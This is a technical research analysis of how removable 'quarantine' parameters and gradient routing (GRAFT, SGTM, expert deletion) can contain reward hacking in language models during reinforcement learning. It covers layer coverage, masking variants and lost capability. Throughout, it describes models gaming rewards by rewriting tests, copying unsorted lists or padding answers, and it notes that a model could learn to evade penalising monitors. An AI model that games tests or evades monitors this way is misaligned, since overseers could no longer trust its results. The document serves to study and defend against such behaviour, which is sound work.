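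The original parameters already held the hazardous knowledge before Jin and colleagues added any experts. A hack that a model first learns during reinforcement learning would pose less of a problem, because the experts meant to contain it would already be in place. Hacks that the base model already used would be harder to remove, as the hazardous knowledge was.

#### How much the router helped

After training, the new experts received 65–76% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17–27%. For cybersecurity, which had less training text, they received only 35–47%. The router can therefore leave much of the unwanted text with the original experts, even with direct supervision.

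In Intern-S2, removing the router penalties raised biology accuracy after deletion from 64.3% to 70.2%. Deletion lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 15.1 points with the penalties and 13.8 without. The penalties therefore seem to have helped mainly by reducing what the original experts retained, although each version had only one training run.

#### Further training without labels

A later stage of the REX experiments more closely resembles the problem of unflagged hacks. After the unlearning step, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back and fine-tuned the whole model on ordinary instructions, without labels or gradient masking. They then deleted the experts again. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model without putting the experts back.

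| Model | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the experts, then deleted them | Fine-tuned without the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Clearly less of the knowledge returned when the experts were present during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues say the router sent related tokens to the new experts, which therefore took most of the relevant updates. That would be absorption, but inoculation could produce the same result, and the accuracy scores don't show which occurred.

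The protection was also incomplete, especially in Intern-S2, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The instruction data excluded life-science material, so the experiment does not show what happens when unlabelled training data repeatedly rewards the unwanted behaviour.

### What a hack-only expert would face

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an expert as a container for reward hacks in a language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) instead uses a mixture of experts in the reward model that scores the attempts, to make the scores harder to exploit.

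The closest test is the gridworld experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Their agent had one expert for the wanted goal, one for the unwanted goal and a learned gate that mixed the two:

$$y=(1-g)\,E_{\text{wanted}}(x)+g\,E_{\text{unwanted}}(x).$$

When the supervisor could see which goal the agent had reached, the episode updated only that goal's expert and trained the gate to favour it. Other episodes updated everything. At deployment, Cloud and colleagues set $g$ to zero.

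Both the gate and the routing were necessary, because routing alone lost its effect over time and a gate alone did not reliably make the experts specialise. The deployed agent almost never headed for the unwanted goal, but it still walked into it when that goal lay on the shortest path to the wanted one. Deleting the expert had removed the agent's tendency to seek the unwanted goal but had not taught the agent to avoid it.

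#### Shared skills

The two gridworld goals were easy to tell apart, whereas a reward hack shares most of its computation with honest coding. In Countdown-Code, a model that replaces the test still has to read the problem, write valid Python and return both files in the right format. A full replacement expert, as in DEMix, would need all of these skills. With an always-active core, the quarantine needs to supply only the computation specific to the hack.

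Even that difference may be hard to isolate. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as knowing how to rewrite a test, from a disposition, the processing that leads the model to rewrite it. They expect dispositions to be easier to isolate when the capabilities overlap, but they warn that after deletion the remaining parts could face situations they never handled in training. For example, if the router sent every hackable prompt to the quarantine, the kept experts would get no practice at solving those prompts honestly.

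A router that works token by token might also switch to the quarantine too late, when the model begins to write the fake test and the kept parameters have already steered it towards hacking. Deleting the quarantine would then remove the model's skill at hacking but leave it inclined to hack.

#### Unflagged hacks

The gate has a large effect on where an unflagged hack's update goes. Suppose that each expert has one neuron, and that both neurons respond equally strongly to the hack. The score that makes the hack more likely is then

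$$z=g\,w_{\text{quar}}+(1-g)\,w_{\text{kept}}.$$

Each weight's gradient is proportional to its effect on $z$, as in the earlier two-branch calculation. The quarantine's share of the change in $z$ is $g^2/(g^2+(1-g)^2)$ under gradient descent and $g$ under the sign-like update.

| Gate weight on the quarantine | Quarantine's share, gradient descent | Quarantine's share, sign-like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert not selected) | 0% | 0% |
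| 0.25 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 75% |

A good gate would ease the conflict between catching missed hacks and sparing the wanted skill, which extra width cannot do. If the gate gave the quarantine a weight of 0.75 on hacks and 0.25 on honest attempts, the quarantine would take 90% of the hacking updates under gradient descent and only 10% of the honest ones.

If the gate treats an unflagged hack as honest work, the quarantine receives only 10% of the resulting update, compared with half when two equal branches always run. An expert that the router does not select receives none of it. A gate trained on the monitor's labels is likely to misclassify the same hacks that the monitor misses.

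#### Training the router on reward

A developer could instead leave the gate to reinforcement learning. The effect of the gate on the score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial g}=w_{\text{quar}}-w_{\text{kept}},$$

so a rewarded hack increases the quarantine's weight only if the quarantine already promotes that hack more strongly than the kept expert does. If flagged hacks have trained the quarantine first, the process could reinforce itself in the right direction. If the kept expert gets ahead, the gate will turn away from the quarantine and later hacks will train the kept expert even more.

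Penalizing flagged hacks would make the second outcome more likely. The model would receive less reward whenever the quarantine produced a hack the monitor detected, so the gate would learn to avoid the quarantine, and the hacks the monitor missed would develop in the kept expert. The developer should therefore leave the reward for flagged attempts unchanged, as GRAFT does.

The usual load-balancing penalty would also push the router towards sending honest tokens to the quarantine experts. With 256 original experts and 8 quarantine experts, it would favour sending about 3% of all tokens to the quarantine, however common hacking was. When hacks were rare, honest tokens would make up the rest of that 3%. The developer would need to exempt the quarantine experts from this penalty.

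In a model with routed experts, GRAFT's two branches could sit beside the experts, instead of one expert serving as the quarantine. Both branches would run on every token, as a shared expert does, while the original experts and router stayed frozen. Every unflagged hack would then pass through the quarantine, though honest attempts would still train it.

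## Which layers and weight matrices to cover

Whatever form the quarantine takes, the safest rule is to put it in every part of the network where the kept parameters can learn. If a layer has trainable kept parameters but no quarantine, whatever that layer learns from an unflagged hack stays in the deployed model.

Suppose a model has a kept branch in each of its 36 layers and a quarantine branch in only 12 of them, with all branches equally wide and equally responsive to the hack. By the earlier two-branch calculation, each branch contributes equally to the change, so the quarantine, with 12 of the 48 branches, receives 25% of the update. Quarantine branches in all 36 layers would raise that share to 50%.

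Training on flagged hacks would strengthen the quarantine's features, but only in those 12 layers. When the quarantine's features were three times as strong as the kept features, its share would be 75% under gradient descent and 50% under the sign-like update, compared with 90% and 75% with full coverage. Covering only 12 layers would also require GRAFT's gradient factor for flagged attempts to start at 4 instead of 2.

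The rule applies only to parameters that training can change. Frozen layers can't learn a hack, so a developer who trains 12 layers needs a quarantine only in those 12.

A quarantine that breaks the rule can still work, because a quarantine in one layer can protect the others through inoculation, which shrinks the update everywhere. Kept neurons might also learn to rely on a quarantine feature from an earlier layer, and what they learned could stop working once that feature is removed. Kept neurons that come before the quarantine can't rely on it, so if a quarantine has to be confined to a few layers, early ones may be safer than late ones. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies which layers a quarantine for reward hacking covers.

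### What existing methods cover

GRAFT follows the rule completely. Ward and colleagues put both branches in every layer, so every kept branch has a quarantine branch beside it. They froze everything else, including the attention blocks, the output layer and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token).

SGTM can't freeze the rest of the model, because it trains the model from scratch. Shilov and colleagues reserved neurons and an attention head in every layer, but some parameters aren't divided this way. The embeddings normally count as kept parameters, but in the bilingual experiment both languages updated them, because many Spanish tokens never appear in English text. Both kinds of data also update the few weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations.

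In their 2024 pretraining experiments, Cloud and colleagues covered only some of the layers. The table numbers layers from zero.

| Data routed | Model size | Layers covered | Where the data was routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about forests and trees | 28 million | 0–4 of 8 | 64 added neurons per layer |
| 20 words related to virology | 0.7 billion | 0–7 of 20 | The first 80 feed-forward neurons per layer |
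| The word "California" | 303 million | 6–18 of 20 | One dimension of the vector passed between layers |

In the forest experiment, called Expand, Route, Ablate, Cloud and colleagues multiplied the gradient reaching the original neurons in the covered layers by −0.75 for the most distinctive words, such as "tree". This trained those neurons to predict the words worse, instead of only blocking their updates. They left the gradient unchanged for words common in all stories, such as "the", and used intermediate multipliers for other words. Layers 5 to 7 had no added neurons and learned from the forest stories without masking.

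Partial coverage still removed knowledge. In the virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues deleted the 80 neurons per layer, briefly retrained the model on general text, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two biology examples. Afterward, the loss on hazardous biology text was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement barely changed the 0.18 increase, so the model had lost more than those words.

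Cloud and colleagues report no comparison with other layers, so these experiments don't show that the chosen layers were good ones. They recommend using small preliminary experiments to choose layers. They used feed-forward neurons because earlier research had found factual knowledge there, and because deleting attention heads did more harm to performance on retained text. The first reason is weaker for reward hacking, which is a behaviour rather than a set of facts.

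### How flagged data can still change kept parameters

Coverage determines where the model can store an unflagged hack. Separately, flagged data can update the kept parameters if the developer masks the wrong gradients. The 2024 method masks the gradients of activations, while SGTM and GRAFT mask the gradients of parameters.

Take a simple feed-forward block with hidden activations $h=f(W_{\text{in}}x)$ and output $y=W_{\text{out}}h+b$. If $\delta$ is the gradient at the output, then

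$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{out}}}=\delta h^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W_{\text{out}}^\top\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{in}}}=\left(f'(W_{\text{in}}x)\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right)x^\top.$$

Activation masking of this kind sets $\partial L/\partial h$ to zero for the kept neurons. Their input weights stop changing because the gradient for those weights depends on $\partial L/\partial h$. The gradient for the output weights (the down-projection) doesn't depend on it, so the output weights keep changing.

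For example, suppose a kept neuron has an activation of 2 on a flagged hack, and $\delta=-1$, meaning that a higher output would make the hack more likely. The gradient for the neuron's output weight is −2 with or without the mask. A gradient-descent step of size 0.1 raises the weight by 0.2 and the neuron's contribution to the output by 0.4, so the kept neuron becomes better at producing the hack even though the monitor flagged it.

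Attention has the same gap, because masking the gradients at the heads' outputs prevents changes to the kept heads' query, key and value matrices but not to the output matrix that combines the heads' results. Activation masking also distorts training in earlier layers. The masked neurons pass no gradient back, so earlier parameters, including the quarantine's own, train on an incomplete gradient.

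Masking parameter gradients avoids both problems because it computes all the gradients as usual, then zeroes those of the kept parameters. But it protects only the parameters on the developer's list, and only from flagged data.

Embeddings and the output layer are easy to overlook when choosing which matrices to cover. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, and changing a row changes how likely the model is to write that token. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains this layer before the rest of the model. Reward rose faster at first than in ordinary training, and the largest changes were in the rows for tokens related to the structure of the answer.

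A model could plausibly learn a simple hack in the same way. In GRAFT's toy environments, for example, a trainable output layer could have made padding words such as "indeed" more likely without any new features elsewhere. In SGTM's models, one table serves as both the embeddings and the output layer, so an update to it changes both how the model represents input tokens and how it predicts output tokens. When a developer adapts a pretrained model, freezing these parts is simpler than building a quarantine for them.

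### Comparing masking variants on biology text

Shilov and colleagues tested several kinds of masking in their Wikipedia biology experiment, using the same quarantine size wherever that setting applied. They judged each variant by how poor the model was at biology for a given loss on other text. They also trained models on data passed through either a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, or a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

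| Variant | How it treats biology text | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Full masking (standard SGTM) | Updates only the quarantine | Better than both filters |
| Joint projection | Also updates the feed-forward and attention output matrices | Worse than both filters |
| Joint attention | Also updates all the attention heads | Worse than both filters |
| Activation masking | Runs with the kept neurons and heads switched off | Similar to the weak filter, but needs more compute |
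| 2024 method | Masks activation gradients, leaving output matrices and some whole layers open | Similar to the weak filter, but needs much more compute |

The variant called activation masking here switches off activations while the model processes the text, whereas the 2024 method leaves them on and masks only their gradients.

Joint projection gives the clearest evidence about which matrices to protect. It differs from full masking only in letting biology text update the output matrices. Full masking had a better trade-off than filtering, but this one change made the trade-off worse than filtering. The extra updates did have a benefit, since both joint variants ended training with a lower loss on the text they were meant to retain.

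The 2024 method did much worse than SGTM for the same compute. By the end of training, its losses on biology and on other text were roughly those the weak-filter model had reached 20% of the way through training. The two methods also differ in which gradients they mask and whether the output matrices can learn, so this result doesn't show that covering every layer is better. Shilov and colleagues cite the disruption from masking activation gradients as one of the 2024 method's problems.

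The number of open routes also doesn't fully explain the ranking. Joint projection and the 2024 method leave the same output matrices open, and the 2024 method also leaves some layers open. Joint projection covers every layer, yet it had the worse trade-off.

These results all come from pretraining and mostly concern text labeled as biology. They support careful masking of flagged hacks but are weaker evidence about unflagged hacks, which update the kept parameters under every variant.

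### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

If reinforcement learning changed only a few layers, a developer could concentrate the removable parameters there. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether it does. None of the studies discussed here measured reward hacking.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the weights of 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, and finds most of the changes in the intermediate layers, where the size of the changes depends little on depth. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that almost every layer and type of matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, though training often left more than 70% of all weights unchanged. The methods could explain some of this disagreement, because the second paper's layer-by-layer results include models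 trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and both papers' counts of changed weights depend on the minimum change they include.

Even a reliable map of changed weights might not separate hacking from honest work. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares five reinforcement-learning runs on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms. The runs tended to change the same regions of each weight matrix, which suggests that the pretrained model largely determines where changes occur. If so, rewarded hacks and rewarded honest answers would often change the same regions, and a quarantine concentrated there would receive more of both kinds of change.

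There is better evidence that depth matters for the skill that training is meant to teach. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers of vision-language models during reinforcement learning eliminated the improvements from training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to play a game, its activations changed most around layer 12, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. Freezing layers to make the quarantine smaller may therefore sacrifice some of the intended skill.

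The best argument against skipping layers comes from training one layer at a time. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds a trainable vector to the output of a single layer, trains it by reinforcement learning, and repeats the experiment for different layers. In most layers, the vector improved the model's performance. No single vector matched a version with a vector in every layer, except when the model always chose its most likely next token, in which case several did.

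Reinforcement learning can find useful changes at many depths. If it can also learn hacks at many depths, placing the removable parameters only in the middle layers would not prevent the kept parameters in other layers from learning them.

### Where hacking features appear

Several studies look for reward hacking inside a model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a coding model that learned to rewrite its tests. The paper uses pairs of ordinary sentences to find directions in the model's activations for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. Each direction correctly classified all 20 held-out pairs at every layer in that range. This result gives no reason to prefer any one of these layers, and it was measured on sentences about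 the concepts rather than on hacks.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses layer 19 throughout its experiments, which penalise activations associated with prohibited tool calls. The original probe became less reliable during training in some runs. A new probe fitted to the same layer scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so information about hacking remained readable there.

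A probe can detect a feature at a later layer than the one that learned it, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive. If layer 8 learns to represent an opportunity to hack, a probe at layer 19 may detect it even if layer 19 has learned nothing.

Tracking every layer during training only partly helps in choosing which layers to cover. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to track three possible precursors of hacking at every layer, including the model's prediction of whether an answer will earn reward. It gives every checkpoint the same candidate solutions, so changes in the probes' scores reflect changes in the model and not in what it writes. But a change that appears at one layer could still have started in an earlier one.

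Experiments that alter activations can show which layers cause a behaviour. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) studies sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because others disagree, by copying activations from a run without social pressure into a run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying them at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, while copying them at layer 18 or later closed 96.8% of the gap between the two runs. The effect came from attention blocks in layers 14 to 18, with no detectable contribution from the feed-forward blocks. The range of layers was the same in Mistral-7B.

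If reward hacking worked similarly, a quarantine made only of feed-forward neurons would be risky in a model whose attention blocks could also learn. The risk is smaller in GRAFT, which freezes the attention blocks. Its branches can still change the input to later attention blocks, but only through neurons that have a quarantine beside them. The experiment also located a behaviour that the models already had, and reinforcement learning might produce a new one in a different part of the model.

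Middle and later layers are therefore a reasonable place to monitor for hacking. The evidence doesn't justify leaving the others without a quarantine.

### A narrow quarantine everywhere or a wide one in a few layers

In Qwen3-8B, 64 neurons in each of 36 layers use the same number of parameters as 192 neurons in each of 12 layers. Nobody appears to have compared such layouts for reward hacking, but the two-branch calculation can be extended to compare them.

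Let $a_l$ be how much an update to one neuron in layer $l$ can change the hack's score, and let $n_l$ be the width of a branch in that layer. If all neurons respond equally strongly to the hack, the quarantine's share is

$$\frac{\sum_l n_{\text{quar},l}\,a_l}{\sum_l \left(n_{\text{quar},l}+n_{\text{kept},l}\right)a_l}.$$

The table assumes a kept branch of 64 neurons in every layer. "Chosen layers" are the 12 that the smaller layouts cover.

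| Quarantine | All layers matter equally | The 12 chosen layers matter twice as much | 12 other layers matter twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons in all 36 layers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 192 neurons in 12 layers | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 64 neurons in 12 layers | 25% | 33% | 20% |

Concentrating the quarantine helps if the developer guesses the right layers and hurts otherwise. In the worst case, the model learns a hack entirely outside the chosen layers, and the quarantine receives none of the hack's updates, however wide it is. Even with a good guess, the quarantine also receives 60% of the updates from honest attempts if those depend on the same layers.

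A quarantine that matches the kept branch layer by layer starts with 50% for any values of $a_l$, so the developer doesn't need to know at which depth a hack will develop, which can vary between hacks. GRAFT's factor of 2 also stays correct at the start of training. With a concentrated quarantine, the right factor would depend on the hack. In the table's 192-neuron layout, it would be about 1.7 for a hack that relied more on the chosen layers and 2.3 for one that relied more on 12 others.

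A narrow quarantine in every layer probably has enough capacity for many hacks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matches the performance of fully trained models on standard maths tests by training only one vector per layer. In Qwen3-8B, each vector would have 4,096 numbers, a third as many as a single GRAFT neuron. The paper notes that other tasks may need more capacity, and it doesn't train models to hack.

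Such vectors would make a poor quarantine, though. Each adds the same amount to the layer's output regardless of the input, so a kept vector and a quarantine vector in the same layer would receive identical gradients from every unflagged attempt, making absorption impossible, as with two free matrices. The quarantine needs enough neurons in each layer to respond differently to hacks and honest work, but no experiment has shown how many are enough.

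A wide quarantine in a few layers might be better if the hack needed many features at the same depth. A narrow quarantine spread over many layers lets later neurons build on earlier ones. The results for single-layer vectors favour broad coverage but don't settle the comparison, because the version with vectors in every layer also had more parameters.

For now, it is better to place a narrow quarantine wherever the kept parameters can learn. A developer with good evidence that the middle layers matter more could widen both branches there and narrow them elsewhere, while still covering every layer.

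## How much wanted capability is lost with the quarantine

A quarantine that covers every layer learns from honest attempts as well as from hacks, and the developer deletes everything it has learned. Wanted capability can also be lost in other ways. The table lists four routes and how a smaller quarantine would probably affect each.

| How the model loses capability | Would a smaller quarantine help? | What else could help |
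|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts train the quarantine, so deletion removes skill | Yes | Running the quarantine on fewer honest attempts |
| The kept parameters come to rely on the quarantine's output | Perhaps a little | Anchor updates, or brief retraining after deletion |
| Hacks crowd out honest attempts, so the model never learns the task | No | A different reward, or prompts where hacks earn nothing |
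| Routing slows the training of the kept parameters | Hardly | Longer training, or less strict routing |

The middle column contains predictions, because nobody appears to have varied a quarantine's size and measured these losses in reward-hacking experiments. Comparing a model before and after deletion also misses some of the losses. If the model learned to hack instead of learning the task, it lacks the skill even before deletion, and only a comparison with a differently trained model would show the loss.

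### Skill stored in the quarantine

If both branches respond equally strongly to honest attempts, the quarantine's share of the honest learning equals its share of the new neurons. The resulting drop in performance can be smaller than that share suggests. Take a problem that the base model solves 60% of the time and the fully trained model solves 90% of the time. In log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, training raised the model from 0.41 to 2.20. If each branch supplied part of that rise in proportion to its width, deletion would have these effects:

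| Quarantine width | Kept width | Share of the rise deleted | Solve rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20% | 86% |
| 64 | 64 | 50% | 79% |
| 256 | 64 | 80% | 68% |

Narrowing the quarantine from 64 neurons to 16 would reduce the loss from 11 points to 4. This example assumes that solving a problem is a single choice and that the full model reaches 90% at every width, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

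Placement matters less for this route, unless the quarantine is concentrated in the layers that learn the task. The quarantine would then hold a larger share of the honest learning, and removing it would remove more of the wanted capability.

The best reward-hacking evidence comes from transfer tests. Ward and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code, then tested them on programming problems from HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and LeetCode. They kept the two-file format from training, so the models could still tamper with the tests. The HumanEval score is the share of solutions that pass every test, and the LeetCode score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

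| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both branches active | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, quarantine deleted | 68.9% | 31.3% |
| No routing, one branch deleted | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| Trained only on the anchor tasks | 75.1% | 46.4% |

Deleting the quarantine raised the scores slightly here, with no apparent loss of wanted capability, but the increase could hide a loss of skill at solving problems honestly. The full model was hacking on many of the LeetCode problems, and a solution that just contains the visible test's answers will usually fail the hidden tests, so removing those hacks raises the score.

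The tests with other prompt formats separate the two effects better. In four of the five formats, the full model hacked about as rarely as the base model, so deletion had few extra hacks to remove, yet it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. This is the most direct estimate of how much honest skill GRAFT's deletion removes, although the problems differed from the training task. It also leaves unclear whether the quarantine held the skill itself or the kept parameters relied on the quarantine's output.

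The anchor-only model scored 6 points higher than GRAFT on HumanEval and 15 points higher on LeetCode. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of deletion, because the anchor-only model trained entirely on LeetCode problems, while GRAFT spent only 64 of every 1,088 attempts on them. The version without routing is a fairer comparison, since it trained on the same mix of tasks as GRAFT and also had one branch deleted. It scored 3.6 points higher than GRAFT on HumanEval and 2.3 points lower on LeetCode, where its results varied a lot between runs. It also matched GRAFT on Countdown. Routing therefore seems to have caused little loss of skill beyond that from deleting an untargeted branch.

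### Skills that resemble the unwanted behaviour

Some flagged attempts also demonstrate a wanted skill. In the toy environment with questions about objects, "A banana is actually yellow" is both a correct answer and a flagged hack. Only the quarantine is trained on it, so the kept parameters don't learn to name the colour from it. Narrowing the quarantine would not help, because flagged attempts don't update the kept parameters, whatever the quarantine's width. The kept parameters can still learn colours from unflagged answers and anchor attempts, but not from prompts that offer no reward for hacking, because none of those prompts are about colour.

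An honest attempt that the monitor flags by mistake is wasted in the same way. Shilov and colleagues tested the equivalent error in their bilingual pretraining experiment by labeling some English stories as Spanish. They also varied how much Spanish the labels missed. For most combinations of the two errors, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering did. The gap narrowed as the labels got worse, perhaps because filtering discards mislabeled English stories altogether.

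Their Wikipedia experiment, which removed knowledge of biology, shows how unevenly wanted capability can be lost. They used ordinary models of four sizes to calculate each method's compute penalty, or how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The strict filter, unlike the weak one, also removed articles on the subjects in the first row.

| Text | Weak filter | SGTM, after deletion | Strict filter |
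|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | 5% | −15% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one. They trained for just as long, with more general text replacing the removed articles. Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in their main results and 6% elsewhere in the paper.

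Some loss on the related subjects was unavoidable because biology articles help a model learn medicine. The weak filter's 7% is a rough measure of that loss. Absorption could explain much of the rest. About 90% of the articles on related subjects updated both the quarantine and the kept parameters, and medical articles activate biology features more than history articles do. The quarantine would then take a larger share of what the model learns about medicine than of what it learns about history, and deleting the quarantine would remove that share.

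If reward hacking works the same way, the wanted skills closest to the hacks would be most at risk. If a model learned to rewrite tests in its quarantined parameters, removing them might cause it to lose some of its ability to write good tests but keep its arithmetic skills. GRAFT's main measure, the solve rate on clean Countdown problems, would not show this loss.

A wider quarantine does not seem to stop a model from learning the related subjects. Before deletion, the version of SGTM with 256 reserved neurons had a penalty of only 3% on those subjects and did 1% better than the ordinary model on general knowledge. That version also used looser masking and trained more often with the quarantine off, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

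### Kept parameters that rely on the quarantine

Training with both branches active optimises only their combined output. If a useful feature needs a total contribution of 1, the branches can supply 0.5 each, or the kept branch can supply −4 and the quarantine 5. The full model behaves the same either way, but deleting the quarantine leaves half of the feature in the first case and a large error in the second.

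Deleting the quarantined parameters can severely damage wanted capability. In the virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which removed knowledge in pretraining, deleting 80 neurons from each of the first eight layers raised the model's loss on general text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on hazardous biology text. Just 32 steps of retraining on general text repaired nearly all of the general damage. That is too little training to relearn much knowledge, so the remaining neurons must have already held most of it, but they had adjusted to the deleted neurons' contribution.

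#### GRAFT with and without anchor updates

Anchor updates are meant to prevent this dependence, but they made no significant difference in Countdown-Code. The deployed model solved 79.2% of clean problems with them (standard error 1.0) and 77.8% without them (standard error 0.5). The hack rate was no higher without them, at 0.4% compared with 1.6%.

Leaving out the anchor updates reduced task performance to near zero in two toy environments and below the base model's level in a third. If the kept branch had only learned too little, performance would have stayed near the base model's level, so the drop below it suggests that deletion caused damage.

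Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary in Countdown-Code too. The run lengths fit that explanation, with 200 steps in Countdown-Code and 500 to 2,000 in the toy environments. But the models, tasks and learning rates also differed.

The toy anchors also taught the task, because they came from the same environment. When the researchers used only prompts with no hacking reward as anchors, they could not rule out that the anchors alone had produced GRAFT's improvement on the task. Training on these anchors alone often gave better task performance than GRAFT, but GRAFT needed fewer anchor attempts to reach its final level, which suggests that the other attempts also helped.

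#### How often the core trains alone

GRAM provides a more systematic test, also from pretraining. Roland and colleagues trained on the children's stories with four removable topics and varied how often a batch of core text ran with a randomly chosen module switched on.

| Share of core batches with a module on | Core compute ratio, all modules deleted | Core compute ratio, one module on |
|---|---|---|
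| None | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 40–80% | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| All | 0.79 | |

When no core batch used a module, deleting the modules did no harm. The modules had never trained on core text, so leaving them on made the model worse at it. When an intermediate share of core batches used a module, the model handled core text about equally well with the modules on or deleted.

The ratio of 0.79 occurs when a module is on for every core batch. The core then never processes its own text without some module adding to the output, and it comes to depend on that addition. Deletion puts the model in a state it never encountered while learning the core text. Training without a module on as few as a fifth of core batches avoided most of the damage.

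Using modules more often in core batches improved stability but made the modules less specialised, which lowered the compute ratio on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92. Removal improved slightly, with the ratio on deleted topics falling from 0.77 to 0.71.

GRAFT's quarantine is on for 94% of attempts in Countdown-Code, 80% in the toy environments and 100% when there are no anchors. The toy setting is therefore within the range where GRAM was stable, and the setting without anchors resembles the one where GRAM failed. The percentages may not be exactly comparable, because GRAM's core ran with a random choice of four modules, while GRAFT's kept branch always runs beside the same quarantine and could come to depend on it more.

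A core that usually trains alone seems to depend little on its modules. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, a module was on for only a fifth of core batches. When Roland and colleagues raised one module's output from zero to full strength, the model steadily improved on that module's subject, while its performance on core text stayed flat.

#### Size and placement

A smaller quarantine adds less to the output, so the kept parameters depend less on it. The virology result shows that this protection is weak, because deleting that quarantine did great damage even though it was small.

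Deleting a quarantine placed in early layers might disable some of the hacking that leaked into later layers, but it would also disable any honest skills that those layers had built on the quarantine. A quarantine in the last few layers leaves less of the network that could come to depend on it, but it doesn't cover the earlier kept layers.

Anchors remain the more direct remedy, because changing the quarantine's size or position does not train the deployed configuration. A developer could also briefly retrain the model after deletion, as Cloud and colleagues did. For reward hacking, this retraining would need tasks without exploitable rewards, or the model could relearn the hacks with no quarantine to contain them.

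### Hacks that crowd out honest work

A model that hacks on every attempt gets no practice at the real task. Ward and colleagues produced this failure with a harder version of their sorting environment, where the hack is to copy the list without sorting it. Of the toy tasks, sorting competes most directly with its hack, because an answer can't be both a sorted list and an unsorted copy. Copying is also far easier than sorting for a small model.

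In the original version, the prompts that offered no reward for copying ended with an instruction about the output format, so the model could recognise them. The harder version dropped the instruction and marked those prompts only by putting the largest number first. The model never learned to tell them apart from the other prompts. It copied lists even where copying earned nothing, and it never learned to sort.

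GRAFT could not prevent this, because it leaves the reward unchanged. Penalising flagged copies improved sorting slightly, because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts. The researchers note that a developer with a good enough monitor could solve the problem by removing all reward for hacking.

GRAFT's method of scoring attempts helps until nearly every attempt is a hack. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, all with reward 1, and one failure with reward 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so the honest success has an advantage of 0.25. GRAFT averages only the two unflagged attempts, which gives 0.5 and doubles that advantage to 0.5. But if a group has only one unflagged attempt, that attempt is its own average, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, even when it succeeds.

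In Countdown-Code, each group had 16 attempts. If the monitor flagged each attempt independently, the share of groups with at least two unflagged attempts would be as follows:

| Flagged attempts | Groups with at least two unflagged attempts |
|---|---|
| 38% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% |

The full GRAFT model used flagged hacks on at most 38% of attempts in Countdown-Code, which left plenty of honest attempts that could earn credit. But real hacking rates vary between prompts, and some groups could have no honest attempts well before the average hacking rate reached 95%.

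Adding prompts where hacks can't earn reward seems to help. In one variant of Countdown-Code, only half of the prompts allowed hacks, and the rest told the model that it could not change the tests. Every method Ward and colleagues tried on this variant reached about the same solve rate on clean problems, so crowding out probably caused many of the differences between methods in the main experiment. The harder sorting task shows the limit of this remedy. Half of its prompts also offered no reward for hacking, but the model could not tell which ones.

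A developer with several monitors could instead use some to penalise hacks and others to route them. The penalties would reduce the reward for hacking, but the model could learn to evade the monitors that set them.

Changing the quarantine's size or placement cannot restore a skill that the model never learned. A researcher could conclude otherwise after narrowing the quarantine but leaving GRAFT's gradient factor at 2. That combination would create a hidden penalty on flagged hacks, which would give the model more honest attempts to learn from and raise its task score. The improvement would look like skill preserved by the smaller quarantine.

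### Slower training

Routing adds little to the training needed in GRAFT's reinforcement-learning experiments. Ward and colleagues found that the full model's reward usually levelled off after about as many steps as in ordinary training. GRAFT was consistently faster than the other methods in some cases and slower in others. The anchors increased the number of attempts by about 6% in Countdown-Code and 25% in the toy environments. The quarantine has about 0.35% as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so shrinking it would save almost no compute.

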